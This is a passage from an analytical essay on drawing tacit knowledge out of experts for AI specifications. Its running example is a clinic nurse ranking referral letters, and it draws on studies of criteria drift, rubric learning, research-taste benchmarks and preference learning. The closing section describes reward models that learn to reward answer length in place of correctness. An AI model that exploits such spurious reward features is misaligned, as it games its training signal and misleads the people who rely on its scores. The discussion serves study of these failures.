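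Its developers and others founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, whose customers now produce over 28 million patient reports a year. Pathologists working on one set of 3,000 rules spent 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten hours or less in each of the next seven. The total was at most about 98 hours, or two minutes a rule.

These figures measure effort rather than accuracy, and Compton owns shares in the company. There is some evidence that the rules also work well. IBM researchers compared four ways of tidying Indian street addresses. All four did about equally well on addresses from the area the training data came from, but ripple-down rules did much better than the others on addresses from all over India.

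For systems of this kind, repairing an omission is nearly as easy as adding a column to a database, because adding an exception doesn't change the stored decisions. Adding an instruction to a language model's prompt, by contrast, can make the model less likely to follow the others. Laboratory results also suit the method because they arrive as named values. A referral letter is prose, so a person or a language model would first have to turn "has lost ten kilos since the spring" into a feature that a rule can test. The expert's ability to recognise an error reduces the need for nameable elements but doesn't remove it.

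### Criteria drift

Ripple-down rules allow for incomplete explanations, but they depend on the expert judging each case soundly. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) that people's standards can change while they judge, and called this criteria drift.

The researchers had built EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. Nine practitioners with experience building language-model systems used it for up to 40 minutes each. The standard task was to check how well GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Participants could write their own criteria, ask GPT-4 to suggest some, or start by grading outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then generated several versions of each check and kept the one that best matched their grades.

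Participants had to grade outputs to work out the criteria they were grading by. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided that only most of the items had to be proper nouns. One of the two also gave bad grades to outputs they didn't think were bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. When asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, the nine participants gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 7, mainly because they were still unsure what they wanted.

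An analyst hopes to get new criteria from this exercise, but the looser rule about proper nouns is harder to interpret. The participants may have realised that their rule was stricter than they needed, as the secretary in Namur admitted about her mandatory fields. Or they may have lowered their standard to what GPT-3.5 Turbo could manage. We can't tell from the study which happened.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would settle with more time, because the changes depended on which outputs they saw. But the participants were mostly judging outputs for a task the researchers had just given them. The nurse has sorted letters for years and probably won't change her mind about duplicates. Her standards for notes to the clerk are more likely to change, since nobody at the clinic has written such notes before.

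### Scores that experts can correct

If people work out their criteria by judging outputs, a system can start from the outputs. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, built a tool called Attune for scoring large collections of text, such as job applications or patient records. A language model compares about a quarter of all possible pairs of records and gives reasons for each choice. Attune merges the reasons into a list of criteria, then chooses the scores that minimise

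Σ wₖ · vₖ

Here vₖ is 1 if the scores contradict comparison *k* and 0 if they don't, and the weight wₖ is twice as large for ties. When the expert drags a record to a different score, Attune holds that score fixed and recalculates the rest. Suppose the nurse moves a letter from 2 to 3 on a four-point scale, and the model had judged another letter, also at 3, to be more urgent. Attune will move the other letter to 4 unless that contradicts more of the remaining comparisons.

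The researchers chose fixed corrections after watching 12 practitioners try to improve scores by chatting with a language model. One practitioner wanted a local change, "but the LLM re-scored everything".

To test Attune, Chopra and colleagues simulated an expert's feedback and gave it to both Attune and a program that rewrites prompts. One test used 86 imaginary casualties whose severity clinicians had rated from 1 to 4.

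| Feedback | Correct scores, rewritten prompt | Correct scores, Attune |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 60% |
| One correct example for each score | 46% | 63% |
| The right number of patients at each score | 44% | 58% |
| Written triage rules | 78% | 86% |

Attune did better in every row, but the largest gain for both methods came from the written rules. Four examples improved Attune's accuracy by 3 points, compared with 26 for the rules. A clinic that already has good written rules should start with them and use corrections to find what they miss. Examples helped more in a test on student essays, where six of them raised Attune's accuracy from 18% to 43%, though the written rubric still did better, at 58%.

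Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation then used the tool themselves. An emergency surgeon saw that Attune had a criterion for blood loss and added one for age, because losing blood is more dangerous for children. Most of the experts thought the lists of criteria were complete, and they rarely returned to the lists after first checking them.

Their confidence rested partly on a mistake. Some participants added a criterion, saw that no record met it, and took this as a sign that Attune's list had covered everything, when it showed only that the collection contained no such record. If the nurse added a criterion for withdrawn letters and none of the 100 letters in front of her met it, she would not learn whether the ranking system needs that criterion. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that Attune can find only criteria that appear in the records.

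### Criteria from comments on drafts

Many experts have spent years correcting other people's work, and their comments are a kind of existing record. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) derives criteria from inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular passages of a draft. A language model reads a set of comments and drafts a rubric. It then uses the rubric to predict what the reviewer would say about other passages, and a judge model scores each prediction from 0 to 10 by how closely it matches the real comment. When a prediction misses, the model revises the criteria behind that prediction. After ten rounds, the researchers keep the rubric that predicts best on drafts they had set aside.

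Six of the nine tasks came from a benchmark with a reference rubric for each professional domain. The revisions brought the learned rubrics closer to the reference rubrics in four of the six domains and moved them further away in the other two. The learned rubrics covered more of the reference criteria in five domains and no fewer in the sixth, but they also included slightly more inappropriate criteria on average.

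This test is easier than the clinic's problem because a language model wrote the comments from the reference rubrics, so the method was recovering a list that somebody had already put into words. Only two tasks used comments from real reviewers, one on research proposals and the other on essays. The final rubric improved predictions on these tasks by 0.4 and 0.7 points over using no rubric, compared with an average of 2.7 points in the six benchmark domains. Essay predictions had little room to improve because they started at 8.0 out of 10, but research proposal predictions started at 3.0. Real comments may follow a rubric less closely, or may depend on things the reviewer knows that aren't in the draft.

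Eight of the nine criteria in the final learned rubric for research proposals describe faults, such as a claim without a citation or a literature review that only lists papers. Comments on drafts could therefore supply the penalties that rubrics written in advance tend to lack. At the clinic, the analyst could spend a month collecting whatever the nurse crosses out in the system's notes before asking her to write any rules about it.

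### Outputs that shape the criteria

Criteria drift is also a reason to doubt the whole approach. If the outputs change what the expert wants, her corrections may partly reflect the system she has been looking at. An analyst who writes those corrections into the specification could make the system's existing tendencies permanent.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, give evidence for this concern. They asked experts and lay people in nutrition and mathematics teaching, as well as five language models, to write criteria for a language model's answers, first from the prompt alone and again after seeing an answer. The criteria drifted and became more alike across all three groups, because all three started writing about features in the answer. Szymanski and colleagues warn that criteria, particularly those written by language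 models, can end up fitted to flawed responses.

The study also supports showing people outputs, because experts added criteria in response to errors they saw, and lay people in response to gaps. But experts often wrote their factual criteria, such as those meant to prevent misconceptions, after reading only the prompt. This suggests that the analyst should ask the nurse for her criteria before showing her any notes, and keep that first list. When the nurse later changes a criterion, the analyst can store the note that prompted the change, as ripple-down rules store a case with each exception. The analyst can then show her a note from a different model and ask whether the new version still seems right. If the nurse relaxed a rule only because one model kept breaking it, she may return to her original standard after seeing a note from a model that follows it.

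Weiss (2026) argues in *Human-AI Collaboration* that correcting a system has a further drawback, because each round of added structure makes experts less likely to notice surprises. He still recommends that experts probe an AI system and correct its deviations to put their tacit knowledge into words. His argument is conceptual and not based on an experiment, but the experts who used Attune fit his description, since they seldom looked at the criteria again after approving them.

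### Errors that nobody corrects

An expert can correct only the errors she is shown. With PEIRS, a pathologist checked the comments before they went out. According to Pacific Knowledge Systems' *RippleDown Knowledge Builder Ver 8.1* (2020), the company's later software sends the first report of each kind to the expert, who may then let the software release others of that kind automatically. Across the company's customers, more than 80% of patient-specific reports now go out without a person checking them. This saves a lot of work, but a new kind of case can match an old rule, and nobody will see the mistake.

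Checking only a sample makes rare requirements take much longer to find. The nurse needs to read 598 rankings to be fairly sure of catching the fault with withdrawals. If she checks only one letter in five, chosen at random, about 3,000 letters must arrive before she has read that many rankings.

*Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* pursues one response, a program that detects when a case is beyond its competence and passes it to an expert to check. Such a program would direct the nurse's attention to unfamiliar letters, but it would miss a letter that looks ordinary to the system, as a withdrawal that quotes the whole original referral might.

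The order in which the nurse reads the letters also affects what she corrects. If she starts at the top of the ranking, she will soon find a routine letter that the system has placed too high, but she may not reach an urgent letter near the bottom for weeks. Her corrections would then mostly teach the system to rate fewer letters as urgent, which is more dangerous than teaching it to rate too many as urgent. To avoid this, the analyst should also give her letters from the bottom of the ranking, without showing her where the system put them.

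Even an expert who reads every letter will miss some errors. A ranking can look right to the nurse until the patient arrives in the emergency department, and the department may never tell the clinic. To find these errors, the analyst would have to trace emergency admissions and complaints back to the original letters, then ask the nurse how each letter differs from one that really was routine.

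## Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

The nurse may be unable to answer that question, even if she is sure that the letter of a patient who later went to the emergency department differs from a routine one. Requirements analysts call such knowledge tacit. Many also use the word for things she described as soon as somebody asked, such as the duplicates she bins every day. An analyst who confuses the two kinds of knowledge will either stop the interview too early or keep asking questions the expert cannot answer.

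### What Polanyi and Ryle meant

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea well known. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, begins with skills. He can say that he knows how to ride a bicycle, but he cannot tell how he keeps his balance. A formula for this does exist. A rider who is leaning by a small angle α at speed *v* has to steer into a curve of radius

r ≈ v² / (g·α)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At five metres per second, a lean of five degrees calls for a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and Polanyi remarked in an earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), that knowing such a rule does not teach anyone to ride.

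Polanyi explains this by arguing that people can tell what they attend to, but are unsure or ignorant of things they only rely on. The rider attends to the road and relies on the feel of the bicycle to do so. If people turn their whole attention to something they rely on, it loses the meaning it had for them. When the nurse reads a letter, she is probably thinking about the patient and relying on the doctor's phrasing. If the analyst asks which phrases matter, the nurse studies the words instead, which is not the activity the analyst wants to learn about.

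Polanyi writes near the start of *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". His example is a familiar face, which we can pick out among a million without being able to say how. He considers the objection that we can tell what we know if given the right means, since the police had begun to give witnesses pictures of noses, mouths and other features from which they could assemble a good likeness. Polanyi answers that the witness still cannot say how she matches the features to her memory. That is a fair answer to the philosophical question, but the police needed only the likeness. An analyst is often in the same position, and can learn a lot from an expert by giving her things to recognise.

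Gilbert Ryle had argued along similar lines in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he separates knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. He argued that people must be able to act intelligently without first consulting a rule. Consulting a rule is itself something people do well or badly, since they have to pick a relevant rule and see how it applies. If acting intelligently always required consulting a rule first, then consulting that rule well would require consulting another, and so on without end. In a 1945 lecture he imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid one every rule and maxim he can think of, and the stupid player memorizes them all but still plays stupidly.

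In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson disputed the distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing a fact. They hold that someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows that a certain way of moving is a way to ride one. But she may know that way of moving only from practice, and be able to identify it only by doing it. Even if they are right, then, an expert may have to show the analyst what she knows because she cannot describe it.

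Ryle's argument shows that the nurse does not need to consult a rule, but some rule could still describe what she does, as the formula describes the cyclist. That would be enough for an AI system's specification, which only needs to match her decisions on the letters that arrive. The chess player is a more worrying example for the analyst, because the maxims were all true and following them still took judgement.

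### Three obstacles to saying what one knows

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, according to what stops people from stating it. He thought that writers on the subject had failed to distinguish these obstacles.

Relational knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't. They may keep it secret, think it too obvious to mention, or not realise that it matters. In the early 1970s Collins studied physicists who were trying to build a new type of gas laser. None of the laboratories he studied succeeded from written accounts alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with somebody who had a working laser. One detail that mattered was the length of an electrical lead, which some builders had kept short without knowing that it made a difference. Interviews can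 recover most relational knowledge, as prompted recall does with surgeons, but nobody would have thought to ask about the lead. A visitor who measured everything on the bench would have had a better chance of finding it, so an analyst should spend a morning beside the nurse as well as interviewing her.

Somatic knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Ikujiro Nonaka's article *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1991) describes how the Japanese company Matsushita struggled to make a home bread machine that kneaded dough properly. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, trained with the head baker of an Osaka hotel and noticed that he stretched the dough in a distinctive way. After a year of trials, she and the engineers had added ribs inside the machine that imitated the movement. Interviewing the baker would probably not have been enough, though once Tanaka had seen the movement,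 she could describe it and ask him about it. Rodrigo Ribeiro and Collins later argued that the machine had not taken over the baker's knowledge. It copies one movement, and its owners still have to measure the ingredients and decide whether the loaf is good enough.

Collective knowledge is held in a community's practice. Collins points out that cycling in traffic depends not only on balance but also on local understandings about who gives way, which differ between cities and change over time. Understanding Society's *Tacit knowledge* (2009) discusses getting through a formal dinner or an argument in a union hall, and suggests that such competence is more like a rough map than a sum of beliefs. An interview can record a current convention. For example, the nurse might explain that "grateful for your opinion" from one local practice means its doctors are worried. But the record will go out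 of date when a new partner joins the practice, and the nurse will probably adjust without noticing.

Collins believed that only someone who takes part in a community's life can keep up with such changes, and that machines therefore cannot. Language models weaken this argument because they have learned many conventions from text. But they are unlikely to have learned the habits of a dozen family doctors in one town, so the clinic would have to supply those and keep updating them as they change.

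The nurse's sorting probably involves very little somatic knowledge, which helps the clinic. A computer cannot knead dough from a description, but for the sorting it receives the same text that the nurse reads.

### Known, expressible and expressed

In a 2013 paper on tacit knowledge in requirements, Gervasi and colleagues sort knowledge by whether the person knows it, could express it and has expressed it. The following combinations are the useful ones for the clinic.

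| Does the nurse know it? | Could she express it? | Has she? | Example | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | She books urgent patients first | Write it down and check it |
| Yes | Yes | No | She bins duplicates | Ask a better question or invent a case |
| Yes | No | No | She can pick out odd letters | Watch her, compare cases, collect her decisions |
| No | No | No | Some letters she ranked low led to emergencies | Look for another source, such as hospital admissions |

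The analyst's notes are blank for both the second and third rows, and the nurse cannot tell the two cases apart until she tries to answer. People therefore easily call both "tacit", and a requirement's absence from an interview is very weak evidence that the expert could not have stated it.

The table also has no row for false statements by the nurse. She may sincerely give a reason that played no part in her decision.

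### Confident reasons that are wrong

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reversed Polanyi's phrase in the title of their 1977 paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned its position. When the researchers asked whether position could have influenced them, nearly all denied it.

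Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked for a reason, people work out what would plausibly cause such a judgement and report that. As evidence, outside observers who heard only a description of the situation were asked what would affect a person's response, and their guesses closely resembled the reasons that participants gave for their own behaviour. If the participants had been observing their own thought processes, their reasons should have been more accurate than the observers' guesses.

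Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the experimenters had asked too much of participants. The experimenters knew about an influence because they had compared groups, whereas each participant had seen only one condition. Smith and Miller also argued that the theory was hard to refute, since a correct report could always count as a lucky guess. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon found reports fairly trustworthy when people say what they are attending to while they work, and much less so when they explain their reasons afterwards.

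Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) questioned the stockings study. Shoppers tended to inspect the pairs from left to right. If they compared each pair with the one before and slightly favoured the latest, position would affect their choice only by setting the order of inspection. "This one feels better made" could then be an honest and even accurate report of the immediate reason. The shoppers also had no real difference to report, because the stockings were identical. Referral letters vary in content, so a nurse who says she noticed the weight loss probably did.

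The objections limit the finding but do not remove the danger. They are reasons to ask the nurse what she noticed in Tuesday's letter, or to have her talk while she sorts, rather than to ask what generally makes her treat a letter as odd. She may answer the general question with a theory about nurses that any outsider could have made up.

An expert's false statement can do more damage than an omission. Suppose the nurse says that long letters worry her because complicated patients need long letters, when she actually reacts to an unusually short letter from a doctor who normally writes a page. If she had said nothing, the analyst would still have been looking for what makes a letter seem odd, and the model might have handled some of those letters sensibly by default. Instead, the analyst marks the question as answered, and the system ranks every long letter higher and the short one lower.

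Review is unlikely to catch the mistake, because the reason sounds right and Nisbett and Wilson's results with observers suggest that other people would come up with the same wrong reason. A second nurse who agrees that long letters are worrying may only be making the same guess. A false rule in a database usually comes to light when the program rejects a genuine letter, but the ranking system would accept the short letter and put it near the bottom.

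### What AI developers took experts' knowledge to be

In the 1980s, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe began long periods of fieldwork in the laboratories of engineers who built expert systems. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), she reports that they thought of knowledge as a substance in an expert's head, which they had to extract and put into a machine. The phrase "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" reflects the same view, in which knowledge is plentiful but hard to transfer. According to Forsythe, the engineers preferred interviewing people to watching them work, and tended to treat what an expert said about her job as a description of the job itself.

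Most of what the engineers left out was social. An expert knows whom to ask, which colleague's report to trust and when to ignore the official procedure, but the engineers tended not to count this as knowledge. Forsythe thought that their assumptions about what counts as knowledge helped to explain why expert systems so often failed on cases slightly outside their rules.

Her evidence has limits. She describes a culture but cannot say how many failures it caused, and she judged the engineers by the standards of her own discipline, which trains people to distrust what others say about themselves. Some knowledge engineers did observe experts and record them thinking aloud. Still, an engineer from the culture she describes would have left out the nurse's telephone calls, since they look like interruptions to the sorting.

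Sarah Lebovitz, Natalia Levina and Hila Lifshitz-Assaf found a modern version of the problem in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021). They followed managers at a large American hospital who were evaluating five AI tools for radiology. The developers had trained and tested the tools on images labelled with experts' verdicts, and reported high accuracy against those labels. None met the managers' expectations when the hospital tried them.

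Lebovitz and colleagues trace the disappointment to the labels. A label records what an expert concluded, which they call know-what. It leaves out know-how, which is how radiologists reach a conclusion in practice, such as by looking at earlier scans, reading the patient's history and talking to the doctors who ordered the examination. A tool that matches the labels has therefore been tested against an incomplete record of expert work. The managers could not have detected this problem from high accuracy scores, because the tools were both trained and scored on these labels.

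This evidence comes from one hospital, and the tools are now old. Some of the missing know-how may also not have been tacit in Polanyi's sense, since a radiologist can easily say "I compare it with last year's scan". She may be unable to say what makes a shadow look wrong, but the labels left out both kinds of knowledge. The urgency ratings on the clinic's old letters have the same gap, and asking the nurse about her telephone calls would fill part of it.

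### Codifying expertise for AI agents

Developers of AI agents have recently run into the same problem. In *4D-ARE*, Yu and Zhao (2026) describe a bank's agent that recited more figures when a manager asked why a region had met only 80% of its target. Nobody had told the agent how an experienced manager connects results to causes, and Yu and Zhao add that experts often cannot explain this themselves. Asked how they know that inventory problems caused a low figure, experts answer, "I just see the pattern."

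Such an answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is tacit, because it is only a first answer. The nurse might have said the same about oddness before the analyst walked her through Tuesday's letter. Yu and Zhao seem to expect experts to say more, since their remedy is to trace each result back through what staff did, what resources they had and what was going on outside the organisation. These headings work like the outlines that help analysts reach neglected topics, and they would help an expert who has the causes in mind but has never set them out in order.

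A case from the engineering company Siemens is more encouraging. In *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs*, Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026) interviewed one expert in simulation software and one in data visualisation for 60 to 90 minutes each, asking about their usual process and giving them example tasks. Both experts stated clear rules. The first said that any analysis must begin by checking whether the simulation has converged, meaning that further runs no longer change the result. The second wanted no more than two variables on one kind of plot, with dashed lines for variables that had not converged.

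The developers wrote the rules into an agent, and evaluators gave its output an average of 2.60 out of 3 across five scenarios. A language model that could look up relevant documents but lacked the rules averaged 0.85. Ulan uulu and colleagues call the convergence check explicit and the advice about plots tacit. Yet the second expert said "dashed lines" in an interview of ordinary length. In Collins's terms this was relational knowledge, and the result shows that there can be a lot of it to collect. However, drawing readable plots may be unusually easy to describe.

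*Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on projects at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Teachers who marked students' work had a written guide, but also relied on their own sense of how much evidence shows that a student has understood a concept. An audit office refined its written assessment criteria after its auditors' work with an AI model revealed inconsistencies in them. The auditors had presumably been using their own judgement to work around these inconsistencies for some time. A system that follows the written criteria literally can expose such adjustments if somebody compares its results with the experts' and asks about the differences.

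*Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (Yuan, 2026) makes the most ambitious proposal. It argues that experts sense weak signals, such as rising tension in a project, before any formal measure shows them. AI systems would record traces of this sensing over long periods and ask experts whether the resulting interpretations are meaningful. The paper does not test this proposal. Since people can be confident and wrong about their own reasons, the experts' approval would not be enough, and the clinic would also want to know what happened to the patients.

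### Research taste as a test case

Scientists call a good sense of which research projects are worth doing "taste". It is a popular example of something that experts have but cannot explain. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models share this sense in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in answer to 45 prompts. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored the proposals for each prompt, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues could then check how often the two pairs' preferences matched.

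| Judgements compared | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| Before discussion, any level of confidence | 53% |
| After discussion, any level of confidence | 49% |
| Before discussion, strong confidence | 59% |
| After discussion, strong confidence | 68% |
| The same, with scores at least two points apart | 83% |

The last figure rests on only 18 comparisons. The first figure is close to chance, so in this setting the researchers hardly had a shared taste until the selection began. Discussion did not increase agreement on average. It was associated with higher agreement only for judgements in which the researcher was strongly confident.

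The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and gave scores at least two points apart. The best model, Fable 5, chose the researcher's favourite 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would choose it 77% of the time. To get this estimate, they drew a random score for each proposal in a pair from the researchers who had not discussed it with the first one, then compared the two drawn scores. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the two researchers preferred the same proposal 83% of the time.

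The gap between the models and the researchers is fairly clear, but the models' scores are hard to tell apart from guessing. With 92 independent pairs, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, and the real uncertainty is larger because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. If all 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested had guessed independently, the best of them would have scored about 60% on average. Fable 5 probably did better than guessing, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and rose by as much in a second format where it saw one proposal at a time.

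Every other model that Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance, the lowest at about 41%. A score well below chance would also be informative, because a model that reliably picks the loser must be detecting something the researchers also notice, but weighting it in the opposite direction.

Something like that seems to have happened to Fable 5 on part of the test. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. Its overall accuracy was 60%, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same prompt. The researchers' instructions, which the models also had, were not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt. Baig and colleagues found that the models relied on the prompt anyway, and that hiding it raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Because this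 fault can be described in a sentence and partly fixed by hiding the prompt, it is poor evidence of knowledge that cannot be put into words.

The written instructions also conveyed some of the judgement. In a separate comparison, Fable 5 scored 46% without the instructions, 60% with them, and 54% with examples of researchers' preferences instead. Models that saw examples often relied on crude shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked.

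The recorded discussions are the best evidence on whether research taste is tacit. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
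| One did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

The researchers managed to put most of these into words once a colleague disagreed with them. The clinic could do the same by having the nurse and the consultant rank ten letters separately and then discuss the ones they ranked differently. But transcripts contain only what people said, so a difference that neither researcher could express would end up under "other" or under a stated reason that was not the real one.

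The conditions were not ideal for careful judgement. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* worked out that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that the models could not search the web. Another asked what would happen if the models could debate each other, as the researchers had.

A model can fail to match experts without judging badly. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) does not assume that the directions authors chose are correct. It reports where models consistently prefer a different direction, often scaling up or generalising the existing result.

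*IdeaTaste* (2026) reports less favorable results for the models. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from the literature up to 2025, and the study compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those with ideas found in no human paper, which makes it less likely that the models had identified opportunities that people missed.

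*TASTE* shows that models given a page of instructions do not yet choose as these researchers do. The remaining judgement could be tacit, or it could be something the researchers would state if asked about the right pair of proposals. The benchmark cannot distinguish these possibilities, because nobody tried to write down each researcher's reasons and use them to predict her choices.

### Telling a forgotten requirement from a tacit one

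An analyst can try exactly that at the clinic. The test has three steps, in order of cost.

The analyst first prompts the nurse again, on another day and with a different cue, such as an invented letter or a pair of real ones. If the nurse now states the requirement, she had forgotten it or thought it too obvious to mention. Prompting recovered only some of the steps that the surgeons had left out, so the analyst shouldn't stop here if the nurse has no answer.

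The next step is to ask other experts, preferably ones who do different jobs. If the clerk can put into words what the nurse could not, the analyst had asked the wrong person. Other experts can add requirements, but they are much less useful for confirming the nurse's reasons, since they may share her mistaken theory.

Finally, the analyst checks whether the stated rules predict the nurse's decisions on letters not used in the interviews. Someone who does not know the work applies the rules exactly as written. The safest decisions to use are those the nurse made before the interviews, because afterwards she might start to follow the rules she has just stated. Suppose she called 20 of 100 letters odd, with the following result.

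| | Nurse: odd | Nurse: not odd |
|---|---|---|
| Rules: odd | 10 | 8 |
| Rules: not odd | 10 | 72 |

The rules agree with her on 82 letters, which sounds good until one notices that calling no letter odd would agree with her on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.692, so κ is about 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

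The analyst also needs to know how consistent the nurse is, so she mixes the same letters into later batches without telling her. If the nurse again marks 20 letters as odd, and 17 of them are ones she marked the first time, κ is 0.81, and the rules have captured about half of what is stable in her judgement. If her second set of answers had matched the first no better than the rules do, the mismatch would be due to her inconsistency, and there would be no hidden rule to look for.

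The analyst needs to ask different questions about the two kinds of error. The ten odd letters that the rules missed suggest that she looks for something she has not mentioned. The eight that only the rules marked as odd suggest that she stated a rule she does not follow, or left out an exception, such as weight loss in a patient who is dieting. For each error, the analyst can show her the letter beside a similar one that the rules got right and ask how they differ, then revise the rules and test them on new letters. With only 20 odd letters in a batch, a change of two or three errors may be due to chance.

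Whoever applies the rules must have everything the nurse had, including her notes of telephone calls, or missing information will look like tacit knowledge. A former nurse would be a bad choice, as would a language model told to use its common sense, because both would fill gaps in the rules with their own judgement and make the rules look complete. Even if the rules predict the nurse's decisions well, she may not decide by them. They might work because worried doctors happen to write long letters this year, so the clinic should repeat the test when new doctors start sending it patients.

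If the gap remains after several rounds, the analyst can treat what is left as tacit for practical purposes, even though a better question might still have uncovered it. Collecting decisions for developers to fit a model to would then be a better use of the nurse's time than another interview.

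## Learning the unstated part from experts' choices

An analyst can fit a model to the nurse's decisions without anyone having to say what makes a letter look odd. Database designers don't have this option, because a column needs a name before anyone can put a value in it. But the analyst still has to find out which features of the letters the model should use, and whether the nurse's judgement is good enough to copy.

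### Learning from comparisons and demonstrations

The most common method is to ask for comparisons. The nurse reads two letters and picks the more urgent one, and a model learns to give each letter a score, R, that accounts for her choices. The Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, converts a pair of scores into the probability that she picks letter A over letter B:

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) ÷ (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

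The probability that the nurse chooses A is 50% if the two letters score the same, 73% if A scores one point more, and 98% if A scores four points more. Under this formula, the nurse can make mistakes, and is most likely to when the scores are close. Developers adjust the model to make the nurse's actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every letter would leave the probabilities unchanged.

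Companies train language models in a similar way. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons to score answers, and the language model then learns to write answers that score highly.

A model can also learn from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a record of what an expert did and looks for a reward function that would make those actions the best choice. At the clinic, the record could be the order in which the nurse booked last year's patients. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, note that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and that the method relies on strong assumptions about how well the expert acted. People may also want a system to act differently from how they act themselves. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, cite earlier work showing that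 people think they want a self-driving car to drive as they do, but prefer a more defensive one.

### Two rules that fit the same letters

Suppose the nurse sorts 100 letters and marks 20 as urgent. All 20 mention weight loss, and she phoned the sender of each one. The other 80 don't mention weight loss, and she didn't phone their senders. The rule "a letter is urgent if it mentions weight loss" matches all 100 decisions, but so does the rule "a letter is urgent if the nurse phoned the sender."

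The same thing happens if a model scores each letter, giving *w* points for weight loss and *c* points for a call. The 100 letters form 1,600 pairs of one urgent letter and one other letter, and in every pair the urgent letter scores *w* + *c* points more. The nurse's decisions therefore give information about the sum, but not about how it is split between *w* and *c*. If the sum is 4, the following models fit her decisions equally well, although they disagree about letters with only one of the features.

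| Points for weight loss | Points for a call | Both features preferred to neither | Only weight loss preferred to neither | Only a call preferred to neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 88% | 88% |
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 50% | 98% |

The difference matters once the clinic uses the system, because the system will rank letters before anybody has made a call. The model in the bottom row would give every new letter the same score. Another ten thousand letters of the same two kinds would not help the developers choose between the rows.

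The analyst can tell the two rules apart with one invented letter, much as an invented row is used in a counterexample check. The letter is about a hernia and doesn't mention weight loss, but it has no patient number, so the nurse would have to ring the sender. If she marks it routine, having to ring isn't enough to make a letter urgent. If she marks it urgent, weight loss can't be the whole rule. If she says it depends on what the doctor tells her, the developers need a record of the conversation as well as the fact that she rang. A second letter, with weight loss but no reason to ring, would show whether weight loss is enough by itself.

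The analyst could write these letters only because she had already thought of both features. A real letter has many more, including its length, its sender and the day it arrived, and any of them might correlate with urgency in the sample by chance. Learning from the nurse's choices means she doesn't have to state her rule, but someone still has to think of the wrong rules that would also fit those choices.

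### Wrong features in learned rewards

The best-known wrong feature is length. If people tend to prefer longer answers, perhaps because these often contain more, a reward model may learn to reward length itself. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one then leading a standard benchmark. Each school mathematics problem in their test had a short correct answer, a short wrong one and a long correct one. The short answers averaged under 190 words and the long ones 477. A reward model that ignored length would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was short or long.

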